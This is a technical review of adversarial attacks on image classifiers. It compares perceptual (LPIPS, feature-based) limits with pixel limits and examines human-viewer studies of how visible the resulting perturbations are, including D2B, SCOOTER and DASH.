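On small colour photographs, perceptual training with AlexNet's features scored 27.8% against four attacks combined. Training directly on all four took four times as long and scored 21.4%. But the perceptual model was only 71.6% accurate on clean images, compared with 84.0% for the model trained on the attacks. The benefit also depended heavily on the size of the limit. When Laidlaw and colleagues used the model's own features and lowered the training limit from 0.5 to 0.4, the combined score fell from 21.9% to 4.9%. Keeping the limit at 0.5 but projecting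 the training images back inside it gave 5.8%, so some of the original protection came from training images that exceeded the limit.

Later work found less protection than these results suggest. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, attacked a perceptually trained ImageNet model with a general-purpose optimiser. They capped the loss just above the point at which the label changes, so that the optimiser would concentrate on meeting the limit. At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, their attack succeeded on 100% of images, compared with 97.0% for the Lagrangian attack and only 38.5% for Perceptual PGD. Testing with Perceptual PGD alone would have made the model seem quite robust, when it had no robustness to the kind of change it was trained on.

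*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ran a broader test, using nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 hardened models for small colour photographs. It scored each model's accuracy as a percentage of what a small network achieves when trained on that attack. Two perceptually trained models had the highest scores in the worst case across the 180 attacks, but these were only 3.30 and 3.04 out of 100. All 16 models did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

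Perceptual training did better on the average attack, but a model trained on three pixel norms came first with 67.76, and the perceptually trained models placed between fourth and sixth. The model from Laidlaw and colleagues had the best score on the spatial attack they had used. Elastic distortion, another way of shifting pixels, was harder for all the models. Dai and colleagues found that longer perceptual training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic attacks. The evidence suggests that an LPIPS limit covers a wider variety of changes than a pixel limit, but training on it doesn't protect a model from all changes that people would overlook.

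### LPIPS as a penalty

Other attacks add LPIPS to the objective and set no fixed limit on it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, start from Carlini and Wagner's attack and replace its L2 distance:

$$\min_{x'}\; \lambda\, d(x,x') + f(x')$$

Here $f$ falls to zero once the classifier gives a wrong label, and $d$ uses features from VGG. The attack searches for a small LPIPS distance, but the distance it reaches varies from image to image.

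In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the new attack and the L2 version both fooled all four target networks every time. After JPEG compression, the new attack still fooled a ResNet-50 on 85.1% of images, compared with 82.1% for the L2 version, and the two tied on VGG-19. On a third network, the new attack did clearly worse when the defence reduced the number of colour levels (79.3% against 84.6%). Adding LPIPS to HopSkipJump, a trial-and-error attack, raised its success on Inception-v3 from 69.1% to 99.1% but made almost no difference on the other three networks.

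Wang, Wu and colleagues report larger gains for transfer. When they added an LPIPS term to BIM with momentum, its success rate on other models rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. They kept a pixel cap of 0.4, which is 102 levels if it applies to pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 23 if it applies to the normalised values that the networks receive. Both caps are loose, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods would compare at 8 levels.

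The perturbations were large but often resembled a change in lighting or contrast. This may be partly because the normalisation in LPIPS ignores changes that strengthen all the channels at a position together. When Wang, Wu and colleagues gave a classifier the perturbation alone, it returned the label of the original or altered image 73% to 87% of the time, roughly twice as often as with perturbations from the L2 version, so the perturbation contains recognisable image structure. They argue from example images that people would not notice the changes, but they didn't test this on viewers.

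*Perceptual Carlini-Wagner Attack* (Fan, Khairuddin and colleagues, 2025) also uses LPIPS in Carlini and Wagner's attack, again because p-norms capture human perception poorly.

### Fooling the measuring network

A feature distance can be too large for images that look alike or too small for images that look different. In 2019, Kettunen and colleagues produced both errors on purpose.

One attack maximised the LPIPS distance between an image and its altered copy, while capping the L2 change to keep the two similar. With VGG's features, the altered image was on average 3.12 times as far from its original as two unrelated photographs in the data set were from each other, though people could hardly see a difference.

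To get the opposite error, they measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy of it, and used that distance as a limit. They then changed the photograph's pixels to match an unrelated picture as closely as possible within that limit. Across 30 photographs, the results looked completely different from the originals and were on average about 16 times as far from them in L2 distance as the limit would suggest.

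Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested the first kind of error on a much larger scale. They used the kind of comparison LPIPS was trained on, in which judges see an original patch and two distorted versions, and kept 12,227 cases in which all the judges had chosen the same version as closer to the original. They then altered that version with PGD until the metric ranked it as less similar than the other. No pixel could change by more than about 4 levels out of 255.

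Where LPIPS had agreed with people, PGD reversed its ranking in 78% of cases with AlexNet's features and 88% with VGG's. It reversed only 24% for plain L2 distance and 54% for SSIM. Changing a single pixel reversed 82% of AlexNet's rankings. Ghildyal and Liu judged the PGD changes invisible from their small size, typically about one level per value, and from their own inspection of the images.

These reversals are less damaging to an LPIPS-limited attack than they appear, because in every case the measured distance was too large for a change that was invisible. This error rules out some good options for the attacker but doesn't make the images look worse. Kettunen and colleagues provide evidence of the opposite error, which lets visible changes through.

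Their experiment shows what an LPIPS limit permits, but it doesn't establish what an attack on a classifier would normally produce, because such an attack has no reason to copy an unrelated picture. The danger can also arise when nobody is trying to fool LPIPS, because Perceptual PGD's step formula favours pixel changes that the measuring network responds to weakly, whether or not people also respond weakly to them.

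Kettunen and colleagues estimated how uneven that response is. For small changes, LPIPS grows with the square of the change's size, at a rate that depends on the change's direction. The fastest rate was on average about 112 million times the slowest. Two small changes with the same LPIPS can therefore differ in size by a factor of about 10,600, the square root of that ratio. A better optimiser can make more use of directions in which LPIPS grows slowly, so the limit may become less reliable as attacks improve.

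For the same reason, if an attack minimised LPIPS, a low LPIPS score is weak evidence that the change is hard to see. The score then partly measures how well the optimiser worked. Human viewers are a better check, and adding a loose pixel cap to the LPIPS limit would at least rule out the very different images that Kettunen and colleagues found.

### Metrics trained to be robust

To make the measuring network harder to fool, Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over many random versions of the two images. It shifts, flips, shrinks and recolours both images in the same way before each comparison. A change that barely affects the distance in one version is likely to affect it more in another. E-LPIPS also compares the pixels themselves and more of the network's layers than LPIPS does.

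E-LPIPS predicted human choices about as well as LPIPS, at 69.16%. In the experiment that pulled photographs towards unrelated pictures, it cut the distance they could move from 16 times the reference amount to 3 times. However, precise measurements need at least 300 random versions, which would make it very slow as a hard limit. Ghildyal and Liu later altered images to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, then tested them on other metrics. Combining small pixel shifts with 20 steps of PGD reversed 33% of the E-LPIPS rankings that had matched people's, without access to E-LPIPS.

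More recent metrics use adversarial training. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used it on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and the metric compares two images by the directions of their lists. One of their training methods searches for the pixel change of up to 4 levels that moves an image's list furthest, then adjusts the network to reduce that movement. Another method uses class labels.

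They tested the metrics on two collections of human choices. NIGHTS asks which of two pictures is more like a third in respects such as pose, colour and number of objects. BAPPS, the collection behind LPIPS, uses small patches with distortions such as noise and blur. The attack could change each pixel of the reference image by up to 4 levels. The table gives the share of choices on which each metric agreed with people:

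| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim, a leading metric | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS, a hardened LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, a metric with provable L2 guarantees | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Hardened CLIP, using labels | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
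| Hardened CLIP, without labels, then tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Hardening raised CLIP's agreement with people on NIGHTS from 87.2% to 92.3%, although it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Croce and colleagues suggest that hardening suppresses features with no visible meaning, so the metric relies on shapes and objects instead.

The BAPPS results are more relevant to an attack limit because they concern small distortions of the same picture. On BAPPS, the best hardened metric kept only 30.2% agreement under attack, below the 50% expected from random guessing. That is much better than 0.0%, but such a metric is still easy to fool.

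The attack can reverse a choice by making the right picture seem too far from the reference or the wrong one seem too near, so these scores don't separate the two errors. Misleadingly small distances are the more serious error for an attack limit. Croce and colleagues offer some visual evidence about this error. They adjusted a plain grey image until the metric rated it very similar to a chosen photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, whereas with the hardened version it had recognisably the right content.

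However, keeping an image's content is a weaker requirement than keeping its appearance. Unlike LPIPS, which compares images at every position, hardened CLIP compares one summary of each whole image, and it is trained to make that summary insensitive to noise of up to 4 levels. A limit based on hardened CLIP would count such noise as only a small change, even in a clear sky.

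## How do the resulting perturbations compare, and can people see them?

When the target was a hardened model, viewers found D2B's changes harder to spot than those of other attacks that fooled the model about as often. On an undefended model, an ordinary pixel attack with a small budget did just as well.

### How viewers judged D2B

Xu and colleagues compared D2B with seven other attacks by asking people to pick out the altered images. For each setting of each attack, they paired 100 real photographs with altered copies. Viewers saw the two images in random order, for 2.5 seconds each, then chose the one that looked fake. Three people judged each pair. Viewers first practiced on five pairs, with feedback. The main study covered 37 settings and 252 people.

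With about 300 judgements per setting, a human preference rate of 50% (guessing) has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so two settings can differ by up to about 8 points by chance. The real margin is probably wider, because each viewer judged many pairs.

Besides BIM and D2B, the tables below include the style attack, a semantic attack that alters an image's colours and textures, and a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly. The percentage after BIM is its cap on the change to each pixel, as a share of the pixel range, so 2% is about 5 levels and 4% is about 10. A higher number after D2B means looser limits. Xu and colleagues report average distances only for D2B and for BIM at 4%, so the L-infinity figures for BIM at 1% and 2% are its caps.

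### An undefended model

The attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 were targeted, so they had to produce a particular wrong label:

| Attack | Success | Human preference | SSIM | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 1% | 100% | 50% | 0.99 | – | 0.01 |
| BIM, 2% | 100% | 45% | 0.96 | – | 0.02 |
| BIM, 4% | 100% | 27% | 0.88 | 10.81 | 0.04 |
| D2B10 | 93% | 52% | 0.99 | 4.26 | 0.07 |
| D2B20 | 100% | 49% | 0.97 | 6.27 | 0.09 |
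| D2B30 | 100% | 45% | 0.96 | 7.28 | 0.10 |
| D2B40 | 100% | 39% | 0.96 | 7.88 | 0.11 |
| D2B50 | 100% | 43% | 0.95 | 8.25 | 0.11 |
| Style, shallow encoder | 69% | 37% | 0.77 | – | – |
| Style, deeper encoder | 97% | 12% | 0.65 | – | – |
| Semantic, 500 steps | 97% | 14% | 0.86 | – | – |
| Spatial, stricter setting | 69% | 27% | 0.85 | – | – |
| Spatial, looser setting | 100% | 9% | 0.80 | – | – |

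BIM at 2% and D2B30 both had 100% success and 45% preference. BIM at 1% also always succeeded, and viewers did no better than guessing. In this comparison, an attacker who only needs the wrong label therefore gains almost nothing from limiting feature changes instead of pixel changes.

D2B has a clearer advantage when the attacker wants the model to be very confident in the wrong label. Xu and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the model's raw score for the chosen label and its highest score for any other. BIM at 4% reached 81.9 and D2B40 reached 80.1, but viewers preferred D2B40's images by 39% to 27%.

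The main text of the paper gives D2B40's preference rate as 43%, while the supplement gives 39% and lists 43% for D2B50. The four-point difference could easily be due to chance, and both figures are well above BIM's 4%. The supplement also lists 50% for D2B100, even though its much looser limit should make changes easier to see, so small differences between D2B settings mean little.

The advantage also depends on the target network. On MobileNet, D2B50 matched the confidence of BIM at 4% with an L2 change of 5.99 against 10.51. On VGG19, its confidence reached only 40.5, compared with BIM's 56.6, and its L2 change was almost as large (11.59 against 12.13). This is probably because D2B took its limits from VGG16, a close relative of VGG19. A change that disturbs one tends to disturb the other, so the attack reaches those limits before it has done much damage.

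For some attacks, SSIM scores did not match viewers' judgments. The shallow style attack scored much worse on SSIM than BIM at 4%, yet viewers preferred its images, by 37% to 27%. The hot-cold attack uses SSIM as its limit. At one setting, its images had an SSIM of 0.85, but viewers took them for the real ones only 4% of the time, and the attack succeeded on 1% of images.

### A hardened model

The results on a hardened ResNet-152 favour D2B much more. These attacks were untargeted, and Xu and colleagues counted a success only if the correct label dropped out of the model's top five guesses. A dash marks a value that they don't give as a number:

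| Attack | Success | Human preference | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 2% | 37% | about 36% | – | 0.02 |
| BIM, 4% | 58% | 30% | 14.49 | 0.04 |
| D2B10 | 61% | 42% | 6.65 | 0.11 |
| D2B40 | 97% | 36% | 21.84 | 0.22 |
| D2B50 | 98% | 20% | 27.08 | 0.26 |
| Style, shallow encoder | 66% | 35% | – | – |
| Semantic, 50 steps | – | 29% | – | – |
| Semantic, 500 steps | about 100% | 4% | – | – |
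| Spatial, stricter setting | – | 23% | – | – |
| Spatial, looser setting | – | 16% | – | – |

At a preference rate of about 36%, D2B40 fooled the model 97% of the time, the style attack 66% and BIM 37%. When D2B10 and BIM at 4% each fooled the model about 60% of the time, viewers preferred D2B10's images by 42% to 30%, a statistically significant difference. When the semantic attack fooled the model almost every time, viewers spotted its images in 96% of pairs.

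D2B's changes were still visible. Viewers picked out D2B40's images 64% of the time and D2B50's 80% of the time, far more often than by guessing. They missed D2B10's images 42% of the time, which is probably still below the rate for guessing. In the separate test of smoothing, they missed images made with the same setting 50% of the time, and the supplement gives D2B40 a miss rate of 41% instead of 36%. These discrepancies are about as large as the sampling error, so the 50% figure alone doesn't show that D2B10's changes are invisible.

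The altered images also worked on other models about as often as images from a pixel attack. Xu and colleagues made images on the hardened ResNet-152 and tried them on four other networks. D2B40 succeeded on 47% to 60% of images, and a pixel attack capped at 4% succeeded on 46% to 61%.

Xu and colleagues designed D2B and also chose the settings for the attacks they compared it with. They ran the semantic and spatial attacks for a preset number of steps, and most of the others until the attack's confidence stopped rising. They acknowledge that such different attacks may not be comparable, and present the results as a rough guide to how D2B performs relative to the others.

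### Where the changes fall

D2B makes larger changes than BIM to individual pixels but concentrates them in fewer places. On the hardened model, D2B40's largest change averaged 0.22 of the pixel range, or 56 levels, which is more than five times BIM's 4% cap. For a 224 × 224 image, the L2 distances correspond to typical changes of about 14 levels for D2B40 and 9.5 for BIM.

The typical change in BIM's images is therefore 93% of the largest one, which means that most pixel values move almost as far as the cap allows. In D2B40's images it is only about a quarter of the largest. Since the L2 norm adds up squared changes, no more than about 7% of the values could have moved by the full 56 levels. (These figures use averages over many images, so they are approximate.)

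In Xu and colleagues' examples, the larger changes lie on edges and textures already in the photograph. In one picture of a dog, most of the perturbation falls on the dog and little on the background. Suppose an attack changes the last two pixels of the strip (100, 150, 200, 50) to 195 and 56. The step between them shrinks from 150 levels to 139, a 7% change to an existing edge. The same changes in a flat patch of sky would create a new 11-level edge.

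This placement probably explains why a larger change is not always easier to see. D2B40's images were about 50% further from the originals in L2 norm than those of BIM at 4%, but viewers preferred them at least as often. At the tightest setting, D2B's L2 distance was less than half of BIM's for a similar success rate.

The style and semantic attacks change the image much more than D2B and BIM do. On one example photograph, the largest change was 255 levels for the style attack and 243 for the semantic attack, compared with 58 for D2B and 16 for BIM at a looser cap. The published L2 values for this photograph appear to be squared, because one of them would otherwise be impossible under its pixel cap at any normal image size. Their square roots are about 62 for the style attack, 122 for the semantic attack, 24 for D2B and 21 for BIM. Xu and colleagues say the style and semantic changes are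 visible because they spread across the whole picture.

### Can viewers tell that anything changed?

A viewer may notice that two images differ without thinking that either looks fake. A slight warming of the colours, for example, can look natural. In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, asking viewers whether two images were the same or different. Each image appeared for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Some control pairs contained the same image twice, and viewers called 4.1% of those different.

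They tested seven attacks at three limits each. Perceptual PGD and the Lagrangian attack used LPIPS limits, computed with AlexNet's features. The percentages in each row follow the order of the limits:

| Attack | Limits | Pairs called different | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2, 4, 8 levels | 7%, 11%, 39% | 30.4%, 44.3%, 55.7% |
| L2 | 600, 1,200, 2,400 | 8%, 12%, 51% | 40.6%, 59.0%, 88.5% |
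| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6%, 16%, 51% | 19.5%, 25.2%, 44.0% |
| Spatial | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8%, 17%, 37% | 28.1%, 34.7%, 55.4% |
| Recolouring | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14%, 42%, 75% | 14.8%, 30.8%, 71.1% |
| Perceptual PGD | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7%, 9%, 25% | 47.9%, 68.6%, 91.8% |
| Lagrangian | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14%, 27%, 45% | 76.5%, 98.4%, 100% |

The L2 limits use the 0–255 scale. At 224 × 224, they allow typical changes of about 1.5, 3.1 and 6.2 levels.

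Perceptual PGD at its loosest limit succeeded more often than an L-infinity attack with the common cap of 8 levels (91.8% of images versus 55.7%), and viewers noticed its changes less often (25% of pairs versus 39%).

But each attack was tested on a model that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist that same attack. A high success rate may therefore mean that the attack is strong, or that training against it gives little protection. Liang and colleagues later fooled a perceptually trained model on every image, so weak protection plausibly explains at least part of the gap. Running all seven attacks on one model would have separated the two explanations.

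Attacks under the same LPIPS limit also differed in how visible their changes were. At a limit of 0.5, viewers noticed 9% of Perceptual PGD's changes and 27% of the Lagrangian attack's. The Lagrangian attack was also more successful, which fits the worry that a stronger optimiser can find visible changes that produce only a small LPIPS distance. Viewers called its images at this limit different from the originals more than six times as often as they called identical pairs different, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe these images as imperceptible.

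Across attacks, LPIPS still followed human judgement closely, with a correlation of 0.94 between the average distance computed with AlexNet and the share of viewers who noticed a change. Even with random network weights, LPIPS did better than the L2 norm. But the 0.94 correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it is weak evidence that LPIPS can predict how visible a change is in a particular image.

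This result seems to conflict with the poor match that Sen and colleagues found for a feature distance. But they used a single late layer, while Laidlaw and colleagues used five layers of a separate network and normalised the features first. The choice of features may explain much of the disagreement, although the tasks and the image changes also differed.

### Can viewers spot an altered image by itself?

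Outside an experiment, people rarely have the original image for comparison. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) included this situation in a study of 20 attacks on six image collections, with more than 1,500 questionnaire responses. Half of the attacks altered images to fool a model that was already trained. When these attacks capped the pixel change, the cap was usually 8 levels. The other half were backdoor attacks, which train a model to respond to a hidden trigger. Most of the 20 attacks were visible. Some automated image measures gave useful guidance, but their scores differed significantly from what people saw.

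Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, ran a more rigorous test on unrestricted attacks, which have no pixel cap. It involved 346 participants and six attacks on a hardened ResNet-50. Three of the attacks change colours:

- SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the image.
- cAdv recolours regions with a network trained to colour pictures.
- Natural Color Fool, or NCF, recolours regions using colours found in real scenes.

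The other three use diffusion models:

- DiffAttack steers the denoising steps with a signal based on PGD.
- AdvPP samples images that are both likely to fool the classifier and close in meaning to the original.
- ACA changes the latent.

Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The images were chosen at random, so participants might not see the original of an altered photograph. Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and show that they understood the task. Six more items tested whether they were paying attention.

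Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered images lie within 0.2 points of each other. They chose this test because a small study can easily miss a difference, so finding no significant difference would not have shown that the altered images looked real. They based the 0.2-point margin on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between random groups of 50 participants.

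All six attacks failed:

| Attack | Success | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Even the smallest difference in ratings is more than five times the 0.2-point margin. This matters because failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that two sets of images look different. The p-value for the claim that real images rate at most 0.2 points higher was 1.000 in every case, so the reverse one-sided test would be highly significant.

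NCF fooled the classifier most often but had the lowest ratings, while AdvPP, which had the highest, succeeded on only 8.1% of photographs. People who rated AdvPP's or ACA's images also gave lower ratings to the real photographs and spent longer on each image, which suggests that they were less sure what to look for. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six attacks, had higher ratings than four of the others, so a more elaborate method didn't always produce more convincing pictures.

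A casual viewer would probably notice less than the participants did, because participants knew that some images had been through editing software or a similar process, half of the images were altered, and the screening removed inattentive people. The attacks may also have needed more obvious changes to fool the hardened target than to fool an ordinary model. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 29, and South African was the most common nationality.

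Automated scores ranked the attacks in almost the reverse order of people's ratings. A combination of seven measures put NCF first, although people rated its images lowest. NCF's Fréchet distance, which compares the features of two sets of images, was 147, while AdvPP's was 1,865. Sample size may explain part of this reversal, because the Fréchet distance tends to be higher for smaller sets, and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful images compared with NCF's 2,700 or so.

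In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as a cheaper alternative to human judges. It gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs but recognised only 29.5% of AdvPP's images as altered. Rating a full set of images this way would cost about $5, compared with roughly £215 for a human study, but GPT-4o missed too many altered images to replace human judges.

Fazlija and colleagues' main criticism is that many papers on unrestricted attacks assess image quality only with automated scores or not at all. Papers that do use human raters typically omit one or more safeguards, such as screening participants, checking their attention or calculating in advance how many people the study needs. Fazlija and colleagues also prefer a graded rating to a forced choice between real and fake, because it shows how confident people are.

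Some of this criticism applies to the D2B study. Xu and colleagues used practice pairs and discarded outlying responses, but they describe no colour-vision test, attention checks or sample-size calculation. Fazlija and colleagues did not test D2B, but they did test cAdv, which comes from the same paper as the semantic attack in the D2B study. People easily spotted the cAdv images in one study and the semantic attack's images in the other.

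### Is the pixel limit to blame, or the objective?

BIM and PGD limit pixel changes, but their objective measures only the classifier's error, so it doesn't favor changes smaller than the limit. Poor-looking images may therefore result from the objective as much as from the limit. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to keep standard pixel attacks but choose between their results by appearance.

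DASH combines ten existing attacks, including PGD, BIM and Carlini and Wagner's attack. It works in stages:

1. Run every attack on the current image.
2. Average the resulting images pixel by pixel, giving some attacks more weight than others. One option in the average is to leave the image as it is.
3. Pass the averaged image to the next stage and repeat.

If $A_i$ is one of the attacks and $x^{(j)}$ is the image after stage $j$, then

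$$x^{(j)} = \sum_i w_{j,i}\,A_i\big(x^{(j-1)}\big), \qquad w_{j,i} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{j,i}}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_{j,k}}}$$

The second formula turns the adjustable numbers $\alpha$ into weights that are positive and add up to 1. DASH learns these numbers by minimising

$$1.3\,f_y(x_a) + \big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x_a)\big)$$

where $x_a$ is the finished image and $f_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. With three stages and eleven options, it has only 33 numbers to learn, and it can then use the same weights on new images.

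Averaging keeps the changes that the attacks have in common and cancels some of the others. Suppose one attack adds (4, −4, 4, −4) to the four-pixel strip and another adds (4, 4, 4, 4). With equal weights, the average is (4, 0, 4, 0), and the L2 change falls from 8 to 5.7. If the two remaining changes are the ones that affect the classifier most, the averaged attack is nearly as effective.

Nafi and colleagues compared DASH with AdvAD, a leading attack designed to be hard to see. AdvAD builds up its perturbation in a series of diffusion-like steps, without a trained diffusion model. The table gives results on a hardened model for small photographs in 100 classes. The second column averages the success rate without further defences and the rates after four kinds of image clean-up, such as JPEG compression:

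| Attack | Success, no clean-up | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 100% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 100% | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.0153 |
| AutoAttack | 82.6% | 76.8% | 0.921 | 0.0167 |
| DiffAttack | 77.5% | 77.2% | 0.912 | 0.0169 |
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 0.832 | 0.0288 |

This DiffAttack is a different method from the one that Fazlija and colleagues tested. On ImageNet, DASH averaged 97.0% success with an SSIM of 0.965, compared with 87.9% and 0.713 for AdvAD. An SSIM of 0.713 is surprisingly low for an attack designed to be hard to see, and it comes from Nafi and colleagues' own run of a competing method, so the size of DASH's lead is somewhat uncertain.

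Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack measures change with the L2 norm, yet it also beat AdvAD on image quality. On ImageNet its SSIM was 0.978, better than DASH's, and it succeeded 98.5% of the time before any clean-up. It has no pixel cap, but its objective penalises the size of the change. These results are good evidence that an attack using a pixel measure can produce high-scoring images when its objective encourages small changes.

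The same attack did worse after clean-up, averaging 85.0% on ImageNet. Nafi and colleagues explain that its usual setting stops pushing once the label is wrong, which leaves the image close to the point where the correct label returns. DASH keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Carlini and Wagner's attack can do something similar through a setting that requires a larger margin, but Nafi and colleagues set it to zero in the version they include in DASH. A larger margin might close some of the gap but make the images look somewhat worse.

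The effect of adding stages is also hard to interpret. Average success rose from 51.9% with one stage to 99.5% with two. Nafi and colleagues attribute this to the second stage helping the attack escape poor solutions. However, most of the attacks in DASH cap the change to each pixel at 7 levels, and each stage starts from the image the previous one produced. If the cap applies separately to each stage, three stages could move a pixel by up to 21 levels. LPIPS rose from 0.0027 to 0.0115 when they added the second stage, so a larger overall change probably accounts for part of the increase in success.

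The choice of image measure seems to have mattered less. The supplement to *DASH* reports a version that replaces SSIM with LPIPS in the objective. Average success was almost the same, at 99.84%, but both scores became slightly worse, with LPIPS rising from 0.0139 to 0.0155. One possible reason is that LPIPS values are much smaller than the SSIM term, so if the two terms had the same weight, the LPIPS version would have penalized image changes less.

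*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* provides a more direct test of the objective, because it leaves the pixel cap in place. Its method adds a penalty on the largest change to any pixel value:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -L(x+\delta,\,y) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Ordinary attacks push many values to the cap, which produces coloured speckles and ringing around edges. The penalty in the objective discourages this. With the cap still at 16/255, it improved LPIPS by an average of 17% without lowering success rates. For BIM with momentum, the improvement was 31%.

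The pixel limit is still partly responsible for visible perturbations. It allows as much grain in a clear sky as in gravel, so the attack needs something else to steer it away from the sky. DASH uses an SSIM term for this and states no pixel cap for the finished image. It therefore shows that attacks designed for pixel limits remain useful when they are combined using another measure, but not that a pixel cap alone is enough.

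Nafi and colleagues relied on automated scores, including the SSIM that DASH trains on, and did not ask people to judge the images. They did not compare DASH with D2B or the LPIPS-limited attacks. A fairer test of feature limits would be to run D2B and a pixel attack with an appearance penalty against the same hardened model, match their success rates, and show both sets of images to the same viewers.
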